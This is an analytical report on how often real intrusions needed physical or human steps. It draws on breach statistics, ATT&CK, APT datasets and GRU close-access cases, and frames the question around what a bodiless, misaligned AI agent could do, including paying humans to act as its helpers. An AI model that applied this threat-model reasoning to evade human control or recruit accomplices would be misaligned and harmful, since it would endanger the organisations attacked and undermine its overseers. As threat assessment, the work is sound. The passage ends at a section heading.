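# How often real intrusions needed physical or human access that software alone could not provide

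## What counts as an intrusion that software alone could not achieve?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system or network, whatever the attacker does once inside. Criminals break in to steal records or to lock files and demand a ransom. Intelligence services break in to read mail or, more rarely, to damage equipment. In many intrusions, the attacker works entirely from a distance. Others depended on a person doing something software could not, such as an employee taking a bribe, a contractor carrying in an infected USB stick, or somebody walking through the front door. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on guards and how much on software updates. It now also matters for AI, because an AI system that can act only through networks cannot do the physical parts itself.

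Two invented incidents show the difference. In the first, a criminal group scans the internet for remote-access servers with a known flaw and finds one at a furniture maker. Without anyone at the company clicking on anything or letting anyone in, the group exploits the flaw, takes an administrator's password from the server, moves to the machine that holds the customer database, copies the data and emails a ransom demand.

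In the other case, the attackers target a regional bank whose internal network they cannot reach from outside. A man with a visitor's badge arrives early for a meeting and plugs a computer the size of a cigarette packet into a network socket behind a printer. Over the next week, his colleagues two countries away connect to the device through its mobile modem and do to the bank roughly what the other group did to the furniture maker. They also do nearly all of their work over a network, but someone had to be inside the bank for the ten seconds it took to plug in the device.

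Real intrusions have resembled the bank example. A group that researchers call DarkVishnya connected netbooks, cheap laptops and Raspberry Pis (small single-board computers) to its targets' local networks. DarkVishnya is the only example of real use in *Hardware Additions* (2018), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. According to the entry, public reports of criminals or spies using such devices are scarce, though many testers that companies hire to attack their systems use them.

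### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers first get into one of the target's systems, which is called initial access. They then spread to the machines they care about. They affect the target, for example by encrypting its files or stopping a turbine, and they get data or money out. Not every intrusion has all four stages, because a spy may not disrupt anything and a saboteur may not take any data or money.

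A human step is either an action that the intrusion depended on, taken by someone other than the remote attackers, or an attacker's own physical presence. The visitor at the bank supplied one at initial access, but it can come at any stage. MITRE ATT&CK's *Replication Through Removable Media* (2017) covers malware that copies itself onto USB sticks, both to get in and to move between machines afterwards. APT28, a Russia-linked espionage group, used a tool that infected USB devices and reached air-gapped computers (machines not connected to the internet or other networks) when someone plugged the devices into them. The group's CHOPSTICK malware passed data and commands back and forth in files on USB sticks, so someone also had to carry the data out. A saboteur might need a person to throw a switch that no computer controls, and a thief might need one to collect banknotes from a cash machine.

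Each stage of an intrusion needs its own coding because the important step is often not the way in. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's annual analysis of security incidents, abuse of passwords and other credentials was the first known step in 13% of breaches but appeared somewhere in 39%, excluding breaches that came from errors or insider misuse.

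### Five labels

Five labels cover what can happen at a stage.

| Label | What happened | Evidence that places a stage here |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | The attackers completed the stage over a network with no human step | Logs or forensic traces of the route, such as an exploited server |
| Remote deception | The attackers tricked a person by email, phone or message | The message itself, call records, the victim's account |
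| Willing helper | A recruited insider, an insider planted by the attackers or a person they hired acted for them | Payments, recruitment messages, a confession or conviction |
| Unwitting courier | Someone carried infected media or equipment to the target without knowing it | Traces of the same drive on both machines, and no sign that the carrier knew |
| Deliberate presence | An attacker or agent knowingly went to the target or handled its equipment | A recovered device, camera footage, travel records, an arrest |

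The label "software only" needs positive evidence, as the other labels do. It is the easiest to misuse, because people may apply it whenever nobody mentioned a person. If investigators never worked out how the attackers got in, that stage is unknown. Routine use of a networked computer does not count as a human step. For example, some attackers plant code on a website and infect whoever visits it during normal browsing. If such visits counted, hardly any intrusion would be free of human steps. Carrying a USB stick during routine work does count, because it crosses a gap that the network does not.

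Two of the labels can apply to the same stage. A cleaner who takes money to plug in a device is a willing helper, and plugging it in is deliberate presence, so that stage gets both labels. An employee who sells a password from home is only a willing helper.

Intrusions that depend on someone carrying in malware are the hardest to classify. The criminal group FIN7 mailed infected USB drives to potential victims. This was deception, but it required the recipient to bring a physical object to a computer, so the recipient was an unwitting courier. The delivery can also be unplanned. MITRE ATT&CK's separate entry for industrial equipment, *Replication Through Removable Media* (2020), includes a nuclear power plant whose officials suspected that someone had accidentally brought in Conficker, a worm that spread indiscriminately, on a USB stick. That person would also be an unwitting courier, even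 though the attackers may not have known the plant existed. The same entry identifies the carrier of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, only as "a willing insider or unknown third party, such as a contractor". On that evidence alone, the stage should be coded as either willing helper or unwitting courier.

Each stage of a case gets its own label, and the case as a whole counts as software-only if every stage does. The invented bank robbery is labelled deliberate presence at initial access and software-only after that. Most of its stages are therefore software-only, but the case as a whole counts as one with a human step. Counting by stage and counting by case are both correct, but they can give very different results for the same set of intrusions.

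### Used and needed

A step used in an intrusion was needed only if no remote route would have done the same job. Investigators are paid to establish which steps were used, and they seldom have reason to ask whether those steps were needed.

Treating every recorded bribe, visit and USB stick as essential to the intrusion will overstate how often software alone falls short. For example, if attackers pay a call-centre worker $500 for a login, the case is correctly recorded as involving a willing helper. But the same company might also have had an unpatched server facing the internet, and dozens of other staff who would have typed their passwords into a fake login page. The bribe may have been only the cheapest or quietest of several ways in.

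An intrusion that came to light in February 2022 could easily be mistaken for one that required an attacker nearby. APT28 wanted to get into an American company's network and found working passwords by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. According to United Nations University, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, then stopped the group from using the passwords over the internet. The group could still try the company's Wi-Fi, but joining it required a radio within range. Instead of sending someone to the car park with a laptop, APT28 broke into organisations close to the target and reached the Wi-Fi from there. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* records this as compromising third parties "in physical proximity". Volexity, the security company that investigated, wrote in a passage SecurityWeek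 quoted that the attack had all the benefits of closeness while the operator could be "thousands of miles away".

Every stage described there is software only. Had the group sent a man with a laptop, the case would have gone down as deliberate presence, and most people would have taken the presence as necessary: the internet login had failed, after all, and radio waves do not carry far. They would have been wrong. (They might have been right about a target with no neighbours to break into.)

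A failed remote attempt is weak evidence that an intrusion needed physical or human access. Better evidence comes from the target's layout, especially an air gap, and from whether other attackers have reached similar targets remotely. Nobody can prove that no remote route existed, since any system may contain an undiscovered flaw. Any claim that such access was needed is therefore a judgement about an attacker of a certain skill at a certain date. The data can also understate the need for such access, because attackers who could not get it may have avoided some targets, and attacks that nobody attempted are not recorded.

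### Why remote deception is a special case

Remote deception depends on a person to open the attachment, read out the code or reset the password, but the attacker needs only a network to make that happen. MITRE ATT&CK defines all phishing as "electronically delivered social engineering" and counts phone calls as phishing.

A company deciding how to train its help desk would count remote deception as a human problem, while someone asking what an attacker without a body could do would count it with software. Labeling it separately lets readers add it to either total. It also guards against a common misreading of Verizon's finding that 62% of breaches involved a human element, which is not a count of breaches that required someone to be physically present. Face-to-face deception is different because a stranger who talks his way past a receptionist is deliberately present.

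Verizon distinguishes two kinds of deception by what the attacker has to do. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits, while in pretexting, the attacker keeps up a live exchange with the victim under an invented story, by phone, text or email. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research body linked to MITRE, reproduces definitions from the vocabulary behind these figures that separate the two differently. These definitions also describe pretexting as a dialogue built on an invented scenario, but under them phishing always gets data out of the victim and pretexting does not. Figures for phishing and pretexting from different years or sources therefore may not measure the same thing.

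### The vocabularies behind the data

That vocabulary is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Verizon uses it to put reports from almost a hundred contributors, among them forensic firms, insurers and police forces, into a common form. It sorts what happened in an incident into types of action, and one incident often has several:

- **Hacking**: getting past a system's logical security controls, for instance with a stolen password.
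- **Malware**: running hostile software on a device.
- **Social**: deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people.
- **Misuse**: using entrusted access for a purpose the organisation did not intend. Only trusted parties can commit it, as the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) spells out. A bribed clerk belongs here; a stranger with the clerk's password does not.
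- **Physical**: deliberate acts involving proximity, possession or force, such as theft or tampering.
- **Error**: mistakes, such as leaving a database open to the internet.

A seventh type, Environmental, is for floods and power cuts.

Counting only the Physical cases in VERIS could miss intrusions that used physical access, because VERIS also records the channel of an action, and physical channels appear under other action types. The published schema, *vcdb-merged.json*, lists "Physical access" as a channel for Hacking, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *action.hacking.vector.Physical access* describes as a connection "at keyboard or via cable". The schema also lists "Removable media" as a channel for Malware, and the Center lists the same channel under Social, so an analyst can fully record an intrusion by USB stick and leave the Physical column empty.

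VERIS has also had no proper way to record the order of events. In notes to the project's code, Verizon named this as the main addition it was considering for a future version 2.0. The schema does have a field for what an action achieved, with values such as "Infiltrate", "Lateral movement" and "Exfiltrate", which are close to the stages above. For its annual figures, Verizon identifies the earliest action it can in each breach.

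MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attack techniques with examples, and it does not measure how common any of them is. It lists 11 techniques for initial access. Two of them, hardware additions and removable media, are clearly physical. Wi-Fi access requires some proximity, and supply-chain compromise can mean either tampering with hardware before delivery or slipping code into a software update. The other seven run over networks, including phishing, exploiting flaws in internet-facing software and using valid accounts. The list has no entry for bribery, so a login that an employee sold would fall under valid accounts, along with logins that attackers stole or guessed.

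When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense matched the two vocabularies, it left out the whole Physical type as beyond ATT&CK's scope. It also left out cash-out and money laundering because it considered them to come after the attacker's involvement with the victim. These exclusions are reasonable for people defending a network, but data coded in ATT&CK will tend to miss physical break-ins at the start of an operation and people withdrawing cash at the end.

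### Attackers without a body

A purely digital agent is an AI system that can act only through networks. It can run code, send messages, and make calls and payments, but it cannot carry a drive, wear a badge or reach behind a printer. A misaligned agent is an AI agent that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

Lacking a body matters most for a misaligned AI agent working for itself, because it would have to find somebody to visit a server room if an attack required it. A person misusing AI could in principle go themselves. Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on data about 793 such malicious actors, whom Anthropic had caught using its systems for cyberattacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical actor had sought help with about 15 different techniques.

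Human attackers are useful evidence here because they usually work through the same channels as an AI agent. Someone breaking into a network in another country can use code, messages, calls and money. If that person completed the intrusion by software alone, an agent with enough skill could do the same, although whether a particular AI model has that skill is a separate question. If the person needed a courier or someone to visit the site, the agent would need one too.

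The comparison is least certain when someone helped the intruder willingly. A software agent that can message people and pay them can try to recruit helpers, and an employee who sells a password by message may never learn whether the buyer was a person or software. But human recruiters have also had things to offer that can't be sent over a network, such as a meeting in person, a shared past or a government's protection. If a case file records only the payment, readers can't tell how much those things mattered.

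## How often do breach statistics record a human or physical step?

Breach statistics record a human step at initial access in a little over a fifth of cases. In most of these cases, attackers fooled someone by email or phone. Willing insiders account for a few per cent, and the statistics rarely record anyone walking in or planting equipment. In nearly half of all cases, the published categories do not show whether anyone at the target did anything.

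Most of these figures come from two annual reports. Verizon's draws on many contributors. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, but it sorts every method of entry that Mandiant identified into nine categories.

### What Verizon counts

Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized to have it. The 2026 edition covers 31,861 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, of which 22,625 were breaches. Most of Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so they exclude incidents such as an attack that halted a factory without exposing any data.

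Some of the cases come from Verizon's own forensic investigations and others from contributors. Verizon has also begun collecting data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. It calls this collection a "sample of convenience" and does not claim it represents all breaches. The stated margin of error, at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches, accounts for random variation but not for the kinds of cases that contributors never see.

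Hacking appeared in 64% of breaches, Malware in 63% and Social actions in 21%. These categories overlap, so a breach in which a gang persuades a help desk to reset a password, logs in and encrypts the servers counts in all three. The 21% is the closest figure in the data to the share of breaches in which attackers manipulated someone at any stage.

Insiders had a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before. Most of them had made a mistake, such as sending a file to the wrong person or leaving a database open, and were not helping an attacker. Verizon attributes just under 4% of breaches (766 cases) to deliberate abuse of access, which it calls Privilege Misuse. Even in those cases, the most common motive was convenience (60%), as when an employee emails company files to a private account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33%.

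The most relevant breaches here are those in which an insider works with an outsider. Verizon recorded more than one kind of actor in only about 1% of misuse breaches, or roughly eight cases. This is probably an undercount, because an investigator who finds that the attackers logged in with a valid password may never learn that an employee sold it to them.

The recorded share of breaches involving insiders also depends on who has to report. Insiders were involved in 44% of breaches in public administration, 1% in retail, and a share that rounded to zero among 7,152 breaches at businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees. Dishonest or careless staff are unlikely to be that rare in small firms. Verizon notes that government bodies often have to report more types of incident, and in more detail, than private companies do.

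A falling percentage does not necessarily mean fewer cases. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) shows Privilege Misuse falling from 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition of the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) to 7% and then 3% in the next two editions. But the number of other breaches grew over the same period. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) based its figures for how attackers got in on 6,963 breaches that involved neither error nor misuse, and the 2026 edition had 20,023. With nearly three times as many of these breaches in the sample, misuse's share would have dropped sharply even if the number of misuse cases had stayed the same.

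### Stolen laptops and people at the keyboard

Verizon's commentary on the 2026 edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) gives percentages for Hacking, Malware and Social actions but not for Physical ones. *My Takeaways from the 2019 DBIR Report* (Miessler, 2019) puts the Physical share in the 2019 edition at around 4%. Verizon's *2019 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2019) covered 2,013 breaches, so 4% would be about 80.

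Some of those cases began with the physical act. *The Verizon DBIR and the art of the breach*, a commentary on the 2019 edition by the software company Synopsys, notes that attacks began with physical actions more often than with malware. This is not very striking, because malware is seldom the first step, since something has to put it on the machine.

What the type covers has also changed over the years. *How and Wow* (2013), a summary of the 2013 edition from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described skimming as the physical crime on the rise. In skimming, criminals fit a cash machine with a device that copies customers' cards. Somebody has to go to the machine to do that, but it need not give anyone access to the bank's network.

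Lost and stolen equipment is easier to track. Cooley's *Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016), a law firm's client alert, lists 9,701 cases of theft or loss of laptops and paper documents among more than 64,000 incidents, about 15%. The 2026 edition of Verizon's report has 525 among 31,861, less than 2%, even after a sharp rise from the previous year. Contributors change between editions, so the long-term fall is poor evidence that theft has become less common.

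Verizon found that people were about four times as likely to lose a device as to have it stolen, so roughly 100 of the 525 incidents were thefts. Only 88 of the 525 were confirmed breaches, and outsiders were involved in 13% of those, which is about 11 cases, or one breach in 2,000.

Those 11 are still not a count of cases in which physical access opened up a network. A burglar who steals a laptop and sells it for parts has not broken into a computer. One who gets past the password and reads the files has intruded only into a machine that had already left the building. The relevant cases are those in which someone uses the laptop's saved connection to enter the company's network, or plugs a device into the network instead. Even an exact percentage for Physical would not isolate these cases, since they can be recorded under other types in VERIS.

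### The "human element"

Verizon's best-known figure is that 62% of breaches had a human element. This does not show that 62% of attackers needed a person's help, or that the other 38% did without it.

Some of the 62% of breaches with a human element had no attacker. For example, a council clerk might post a tax letter to the wrong house, a mistake classified in VERIS as misdelivery. Misdelivery made up 61% of errors across the 2026 data, or roughly a thousand breaches, and 88% of errors in public administration.

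Social actions appeared in 21% of breaches and the error pattern covered 8%, so deception and mistakes together account for at most 29% of breaches, less than half of the 62%. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* correctly names social engineering, pretexting and user error as major contributors to the 62%, but something else must account for most of it.

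That something is very probably stolen passwords, which attackers used in 36% of breaches. Verizon's web page on the 2026 edition lists stolen credentials beside phishing and social engineering in describing the human element. *VISN Forum 2024 April Incident Insights* (2024), a set of slides from OVIC, the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria, shows that the 2023 edition's definition also included stolen credentials, along with error, privilege misuse and social engineering. The figures for small businesses fit this explanation well. Their recorded breaches contain almost no errors or insiders, and phishing was the way in for only 9%, yet 45% had a human element. Attackers used stolen credentials in 38%.

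Whether a stolen password involves a human step depends on how the thief got it, and Verizon says this is often unknown. An employee may have typed it into a fake login page last week, or it may have leaked from some other company's database years ago. Attackers can also avoid dealing with anyone at the target by buying from access brokers, criminals who break into organisations and sell the way in. Ordinary accounts typically sell for around $700 and administrators' accounts for around $1,300.

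The measure also leaves out the people who would matter most to an attacker without a body. Verizon describes it as the "non-intentional" human contribution, which would exclude an employee who sells a login or a visitor who plants a device. The 2023 edition included misuse and reported 74%, so the difference between 74% and 62% is not evidence that people matter less now. The true share of intrusions with a human step could be higher or lower than 62%, because the figure includes some breaches without such a step and omits some that had one.

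### How attackers got in

Figures for initial access are more relevant here because they identify a specific step rather than a general theme. Verizon calculates them for breaches that involved neither error nor misuse, which excludes misdirected letters but also insiders. Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of these breaches, phishing in 16%, stolen or guessed credentials in 13%, and pretexting (live deception) in 6%.

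So at least 22% began with remote deception and 31% with a software flaw. The four routes total only 66%. The number of breaches Verizon used to calculate these shares almost equals the total that were neither errors nor misuse, so the remaining third probably includes many breaches where nobody established how the attackers got in.

The shares also shift when Verizon changes its categories. Credential abuse was the leading route a year earlier, at 22%, but fell to 13%, partly because Verizon began tracking pretexting separately for the first time. Cases in which a caller tricked someone into revealing a password had often been counted as credential abuse. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

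Mandiant's categories are broader and include insiders. Its data come from over 500,000 hours of incident response during 2025. The shares below are percentages of the investigations in which Mandiant identified how the attackers first got in.

| Way in | Share | Human step at initial access? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited software vulnerability | 32% | No |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Yes |
| Prior compromise by another group | 10% | Depends on how the first group got in |
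| Stolen credentials | 9% | Depends on how the password leaked |
| Web compromise | 8% | Yes for fake downloads, no for infection during normal browsing |
| Email phishing | 6% | Yes |
| Insider | 6% | Yes |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Depends on how the attackers reached the third party |
| Other | 13% | Yes for some methods, no for others |

Voice phishing, email phishing and insiders account for 11%, 6% and 6% of these investigations, so at least 23% had a human step at initial access. Exploits account for another 32%. It is reasonable to count these as software only, because the flaws Mandiant saw attackers use most were in business software on internet-facing servers and let an attacker run code without logging in. A human step is certain or possible in the remaining 68%, so the share with a human step at initial access is between 23% and 68%.

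The range is wide because five categories, with 45 of the 100 cases, include both intrusions that involved a human or physical step and intrusions that did not. For example, when one group gets in and passes the access to a second, sometimes in under 30 seconds, Mandiant files the second group's intrusion under prior compromise. The first group may have exploited a server or persuaded an employee to install a fake browser update.

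The stolen credentials category in Mandiant's data has the same problem as in Verizon's. Mandiant uses it mainly for cases in which the first sign of an intrusion is the attacker logging in with a valid password. Any earlier steps, including a conversation with an employee, may have left no trace on the victim's systems.

"Other" includes brute force, which means trying passwords until one works, and attacks that slip database commands into a website's input fields. Neither needs anyone's help. The category also includes ClickFix, in which a web page tells visitors to fix a problem or prove they are human by pasting a command into their own computer. ClickFix does need someone's help, so the true figure is above 23%, but it is below 68% because the category also includes brute force. Mandiant does not split the category further, so nobody can work out the exact figure from this data.

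Cases where investigators never found how the intruder got in could widen the range further. If Mandiant had failed to find the route in a third of all its cases (an invented figure), the share that certainly involved a human step would fall to about 15%, and the maximum possible share would rise to about 79%.

The 23 cases need to be divided differently to show what software could do by itself. In 17 of them, the attackers deceived people from a distance, which takes a phone line or an email account. Only the 6 insider cases involved a person who knowingly abused access, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers whom companies had hired. The table has no category for USB sticks, planted devices or people entering a server room without permission. Such cases may be counted under "Other", but the methods Mandiant lists there do not include them.

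Attackers used all of these steps but may not have needed them, since the trends suggest that attackers readily change routes. Email phishing was the way in for 22% of Mandiant's investigations in 2022, 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. Mandiant also changed how it distinguishes the two, so part of the change may be relabelling. In Verizon's data, exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31% in a single year. If criminals in general can switch routes this quickly, few of them can have depended on any particular one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single well-defended target, because it may have only one way in.

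### How far the two sources agree

The two reports' figures for exploits are very close, at 31% and 32%. Verizon probably did not recount Mandiant's cases, since neither Mandiant nor Google is on its list of contributors. However, the two datasets are not fully independent, because their periods overlap by ten months and both include victims of the same campaign against Oracle's business software.

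The same calculation on Verizon's figures gives a minimum of 22% and a maximum of 69%, almost identical to Mandiant's range. The match is partly coincidence, because Mandiant's minimum of 23% includes six percentage points from insiders, whom Verizon left out. Without them, Mandiant's minimum would be 17%.

Verizon's and Mandiant's figures differ on how attackers most often deceive people. Phishing by message was nearly three times as common as live pretexting in Verizon's data, while voice phishing was nearly twice as common as email phishing in Mandiant's. Verizon counts text messages as phishing and email conversations as pretexting, but these differences in definition are probably too small to reverse the order. The gap more likely reflects who the victims were and which of them could afford Mandiant. It matters a good deal for training staff but much less here, because both kinds of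 deception work over a network.

The two reports' figures differ most for third-party involvement, at 48% in Verizon's and 5% in Mandiant's, but the companies count different things. Verizon includes most breaches in which attackers exploited a flaw in a supplier's product, while Mandiant includes only those in which they first took over another organisation's accounts or systems.

### What the caseloads miss

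According to Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, an attack reaches either report only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, it meets the criteria for inclusion, and a contributor has access to it. Verizon adds that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data than publicly disclosed ones. Among attackers, intelligence services are best able to send an agent or recruit an insider, and governments have the most reason to keep quiet when they find one. The missing cases are therefore likely to involve physical access more often than the recorded ones.

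Ransomware, by contrast, raises the software-only share in the averages. It figured in 48% of Verizon's breaches, though Verizon concedes that such common attacks may be overrepresented because samples are so easy to get. Some may not have happened, since gangs invent victims to build a reputation. The real attacks are mostly opportunistic, with gangs looking for any organisation that has a leaked password or an unpatched device. Where Verizon knew the victim's size, about 96% of ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses. A gang with thousands of possible victims has no reason to send someone in person. A high software-only share among ransomware victims shows that many organisations are easy to reach over the internet, but it is little evidence of whether software alone would be enough against a weapons laboratory or a central bank.

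Data on industrial sabotage are even scarcer. Verizon recorded almost 800 incidents at mining companies and utilities but had too little information on attacks against industrial equipment to analyze them in detail. Because a breach requires the disclosure of data, nearly every percentage above would also exclude an operation that only damaged machinery.

Both reports are also most informative about the first step of an intrusion. If a gang got in through an unpatched server and later bribed an administrator to switch off the backups, Mandiant's table would list the intrusion under exploits. Verizon's counts of actions cover the whole breach, but they don't show which action the rest depended on.

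The data also predate the strongest AI models of 2026, since Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025. Mandiant saw attackers use AI increasingly during 2025, but did not consider it the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI. Verizon wrote most of its discussion of AI and software flaws in February 2026, but had to update it because by April new models had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that leading experts were anxious. It advised organisations to prepare for a large number of patches. Better tools for finding flaws would tend to raise the share of intrusions that software alone can complete, at least until organisations patch those flaws. Models that can hold a convincing phone conversation would tend to raise the share that begins with deception.

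## How often have attackers gone to the target or planted a device there?

Intelligence services can send someone to a target more easily than most criminals can, so records of state-backed campaigns are a likely place to find the visits that breach statistics miss. Two research teams have coded public reports of such campaigns and found almost no cases of physical entry. But American prosecutors have described at least four trips abroad by Russian officers to break into networks from close by.

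### Two datasets of state-backed campaigns

*A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023, most of them by security companies. The reports name 446 attackers, 263 of them sponsored by governments. The sponsors of the rest are unknown, so some of the cases may be ordinary crime.

The team grouped attackers' entry methods into 12 categories. Malicious documents were the most common, with an average of 54.6 incidents a year, followed by spear phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular recipient) with 53.6 and exploited software vulnerabilities with 38.9. These counts overlap because a campaign can use several methods, and a malicious document often arrives in a spear-phishing email.

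Removable media, such as USB sticks, is one of the 12 categories but not one of the three most common. There is a category for "meta data monitoring" but none for insiders, planted devices, physical entry or attackers working near the target, such as from a laptop in its car park.

The researchers also used software to do most of the reading. A search tool picked out the passages in each report that seemed relevant to a question, and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, used them to answer it. The model identified how attackers got in for 1,186 of the reports. When the researchers checked a sample of about 120 reports by hand, 89% of the model's answers about how attackers got in were correct, but it had missed 23% of the entry methods the reports mentioned.

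Errors on this scale would not change which methods are most common, but they could easily make the count for a rare method unreliable. The three largest categories have about 1,470 entries over the decade, and an 11% error rate would make roughly 160 of them wrong. If even ten of those were actually USB cases, the count for removable media could change a great deal.

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) coded fewer campaigns in *Software Updates Strategies*, but did so by hand. They collected more than 500 reports and blog posts about 86 groups, covering January 2008 to January 2020. Two researchers independently read each report and classified the attackers' way in by MITRE ATT&CK's list of initial access techniques, and a third resolved disagreements. The first two agreed well on the ways in, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected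 by chance.

The paper covers 352 campaigns, though its summary gives the number as 350. Of these, 162 exploited at least one software vulnerability and 190 exploited none. The numbers below add up to more than 352 because some campaigns used several ways in.

| Way in | Campaigns |
|---|---|
| Spear phishing | 252 |
| Compromised or malicious website | 49 |
| Exploited internet-facing software | 10 |
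| Supply-chain compromise | 5 |
| Valid accounts | 4 |
| External remote services | 3 |
| Removable media | 1 |
| Undetermined | 47 |

One campaign in 352 is 0.28%. The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with so small a count, so Wilson's is a better choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The share is 1 of 352 campaigns, or 0.28%, with a 95% interval of 0.05% to 1.6%. Excluding the 47 campaigns with an unknown way in raises the share to 0.33% and the upper limit to 1.8%.

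The interval accounts only for chance. If all 47 unknown cases had begun with a USB stick or a visit, the share would be 13.6%, the highest the unknown cases could make it. A share that high is very unlikely, since attackers used remote methods in nearly all the campaigns where the way in is known.

The single removable-media case doesn't show that an attacker visited the target either, because whoever carried the drive may not have known what was on it. ATT&CK would class planted devices as hardware additions, and Di Tizio and colleagues list no campaigns in that category. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of about 1.1% for zero cases out of 352.

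Both datasets record only how attackers first got in. If attackers got in by email and then used USB sticks to reach machines with no internet connection, the sticks would not count. Equipment altered in transit would count as supply-chain compromise, if at all.

### Russian officers who travelled to their targets

On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. Their target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was investigating the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. The fullest public account is a 2018 indictment in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*.

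According to the indictment, an official from the Russian embassy escorted the men through customs, and they checked into a hotel next to the OPCW. The next day two of them rented a car and hid in its boot equipment that could intercept Wi-Fi signals from a distance and collect users' login details. On 13 April they parked beside the OPCW with the boot facing the building and an antenna under a jacket. Somebody had to put the car there, but the operator could control the equipment from a laptop or over a 4G connection, and so could have been in Moscow.

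Dutch military intelligence interrupted them soon after they switched it on. PBS reported that, according to the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, the Netherlands immediately expelled all four. They left behind the equipment and a backpack containing more, including a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a small device for intercepting wireless traffic. They had also bought train tickets to Bern for 17 April and planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that did analysis for the OPCW.

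Data on the equipment showed where some of the men had been before. At least one item had connected to hotel Wi-Fi in Lausanne, Switzerland, in September 2016 and in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. A picture stored on the equipment placed one officer, Evgenii Serebriakov, at the Rio de Janeiro Olympics in August 2016. Infosecurity Magazine's *GRU Officers Allegedly Hacked Wi-Fi Networks Worldwide* links the Malaysian stop to the investigation into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine.

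Prosecutors describe the Rio and Lausanne operations in more detail. Both targeted sports officials who had exposed Russian doping or called for a ban on Russian athletes. Aleksei Morenets went to Rio alone in July 2016 and returned with Serebriakov in August. While they were there, a colleague, Ivan Yermakov, researched a hotel chain where officials were staying, the routers some of its hotels used and how to break into those routers.

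On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two men left, an anti-doping official from the International Olympic Committee logged in from Brazil to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) database. The officers captured the official's username and password. Later that month their unit used them to export athletes' medical records, but it could reach only the data available to that official's accounts.

In Lausanne the two men stayed at or near the hotel hosting an anti-doping conference. They broke into the hotel's Wi-Fi and used it to get into the laptop of an official from the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport. The next day the official found an email in the sent folder that he or she had not written, with the garbled phone signature "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". By then the intruders were moving from the laptop into the organisation's network in Canada, where they kept access until at least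 24 October.

All of this remains an allegation. *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the charges, states that the defendants are presumed innocent. The Hague operation has the strongest public evidence, because Dutch officers caught the men with their equipment.

### Why they went in person

The prosecutors say the unit usually worked remotely from Russia and sent people when remote hacking failed to capture passwords or when the captured accounts did not give access to the information it wanted.

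This explanation fits the August trip to Rio. Earlier that month the unit had sent fake emails to eleven WADA employees. About four clicked on the link and had their passwords stolen, so the unit could get into their accounts. But the medical records came from an official in Rio who had access to the database.

That explanation fits the July trip less well. Morenets was in Rio from 10 to 19 July, but the earliest dated remote activity against WADA in the Pennsylvania indictment is a scan of its network on 18 July, and the first phishing emails went out in August. The July trip looks more like preparation for an event that the targets were bound to attend than a last resort. The Department of Justice says only that failed or insufficient remote access was "likely" the reason for going to Rio. For Lausanne and The Hague, prosecutors describe no earlier remote attempt on the same organisation.

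The unit also broke into similar organisations without any reported travel. Between December 2016 and January 2017 it took more than 100 documents from the computer of FIFA's top anti-doping official, and it got into the computers of at least four officials at the world athletics federation. These officials held similar information to those in Rio and Lausanne, so visits were probably not the only way to reach anti-doping officials, though a remote attack on any one of them might still have failed.

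The GRU may have had other motives for sending officers to the target. In *GRU 26165*, an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sherman (2022) points out that the known on-site operations were aimed at investigations that could embarrass the Russian government. The GRU also has a reputation for taking risks. An agency that is in a hurry and has officers protected by diplomatic passports may send them because a visit is quick.

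The visits to Rio and Lausanne were part of the attacks, and both count as deliberate presence. The evidence that the attackers needed to make them is weak, except perhaps for the second trip to Rio. The Hague operation produced no known intrusion.

### Reaching the Wi-Fi without going there

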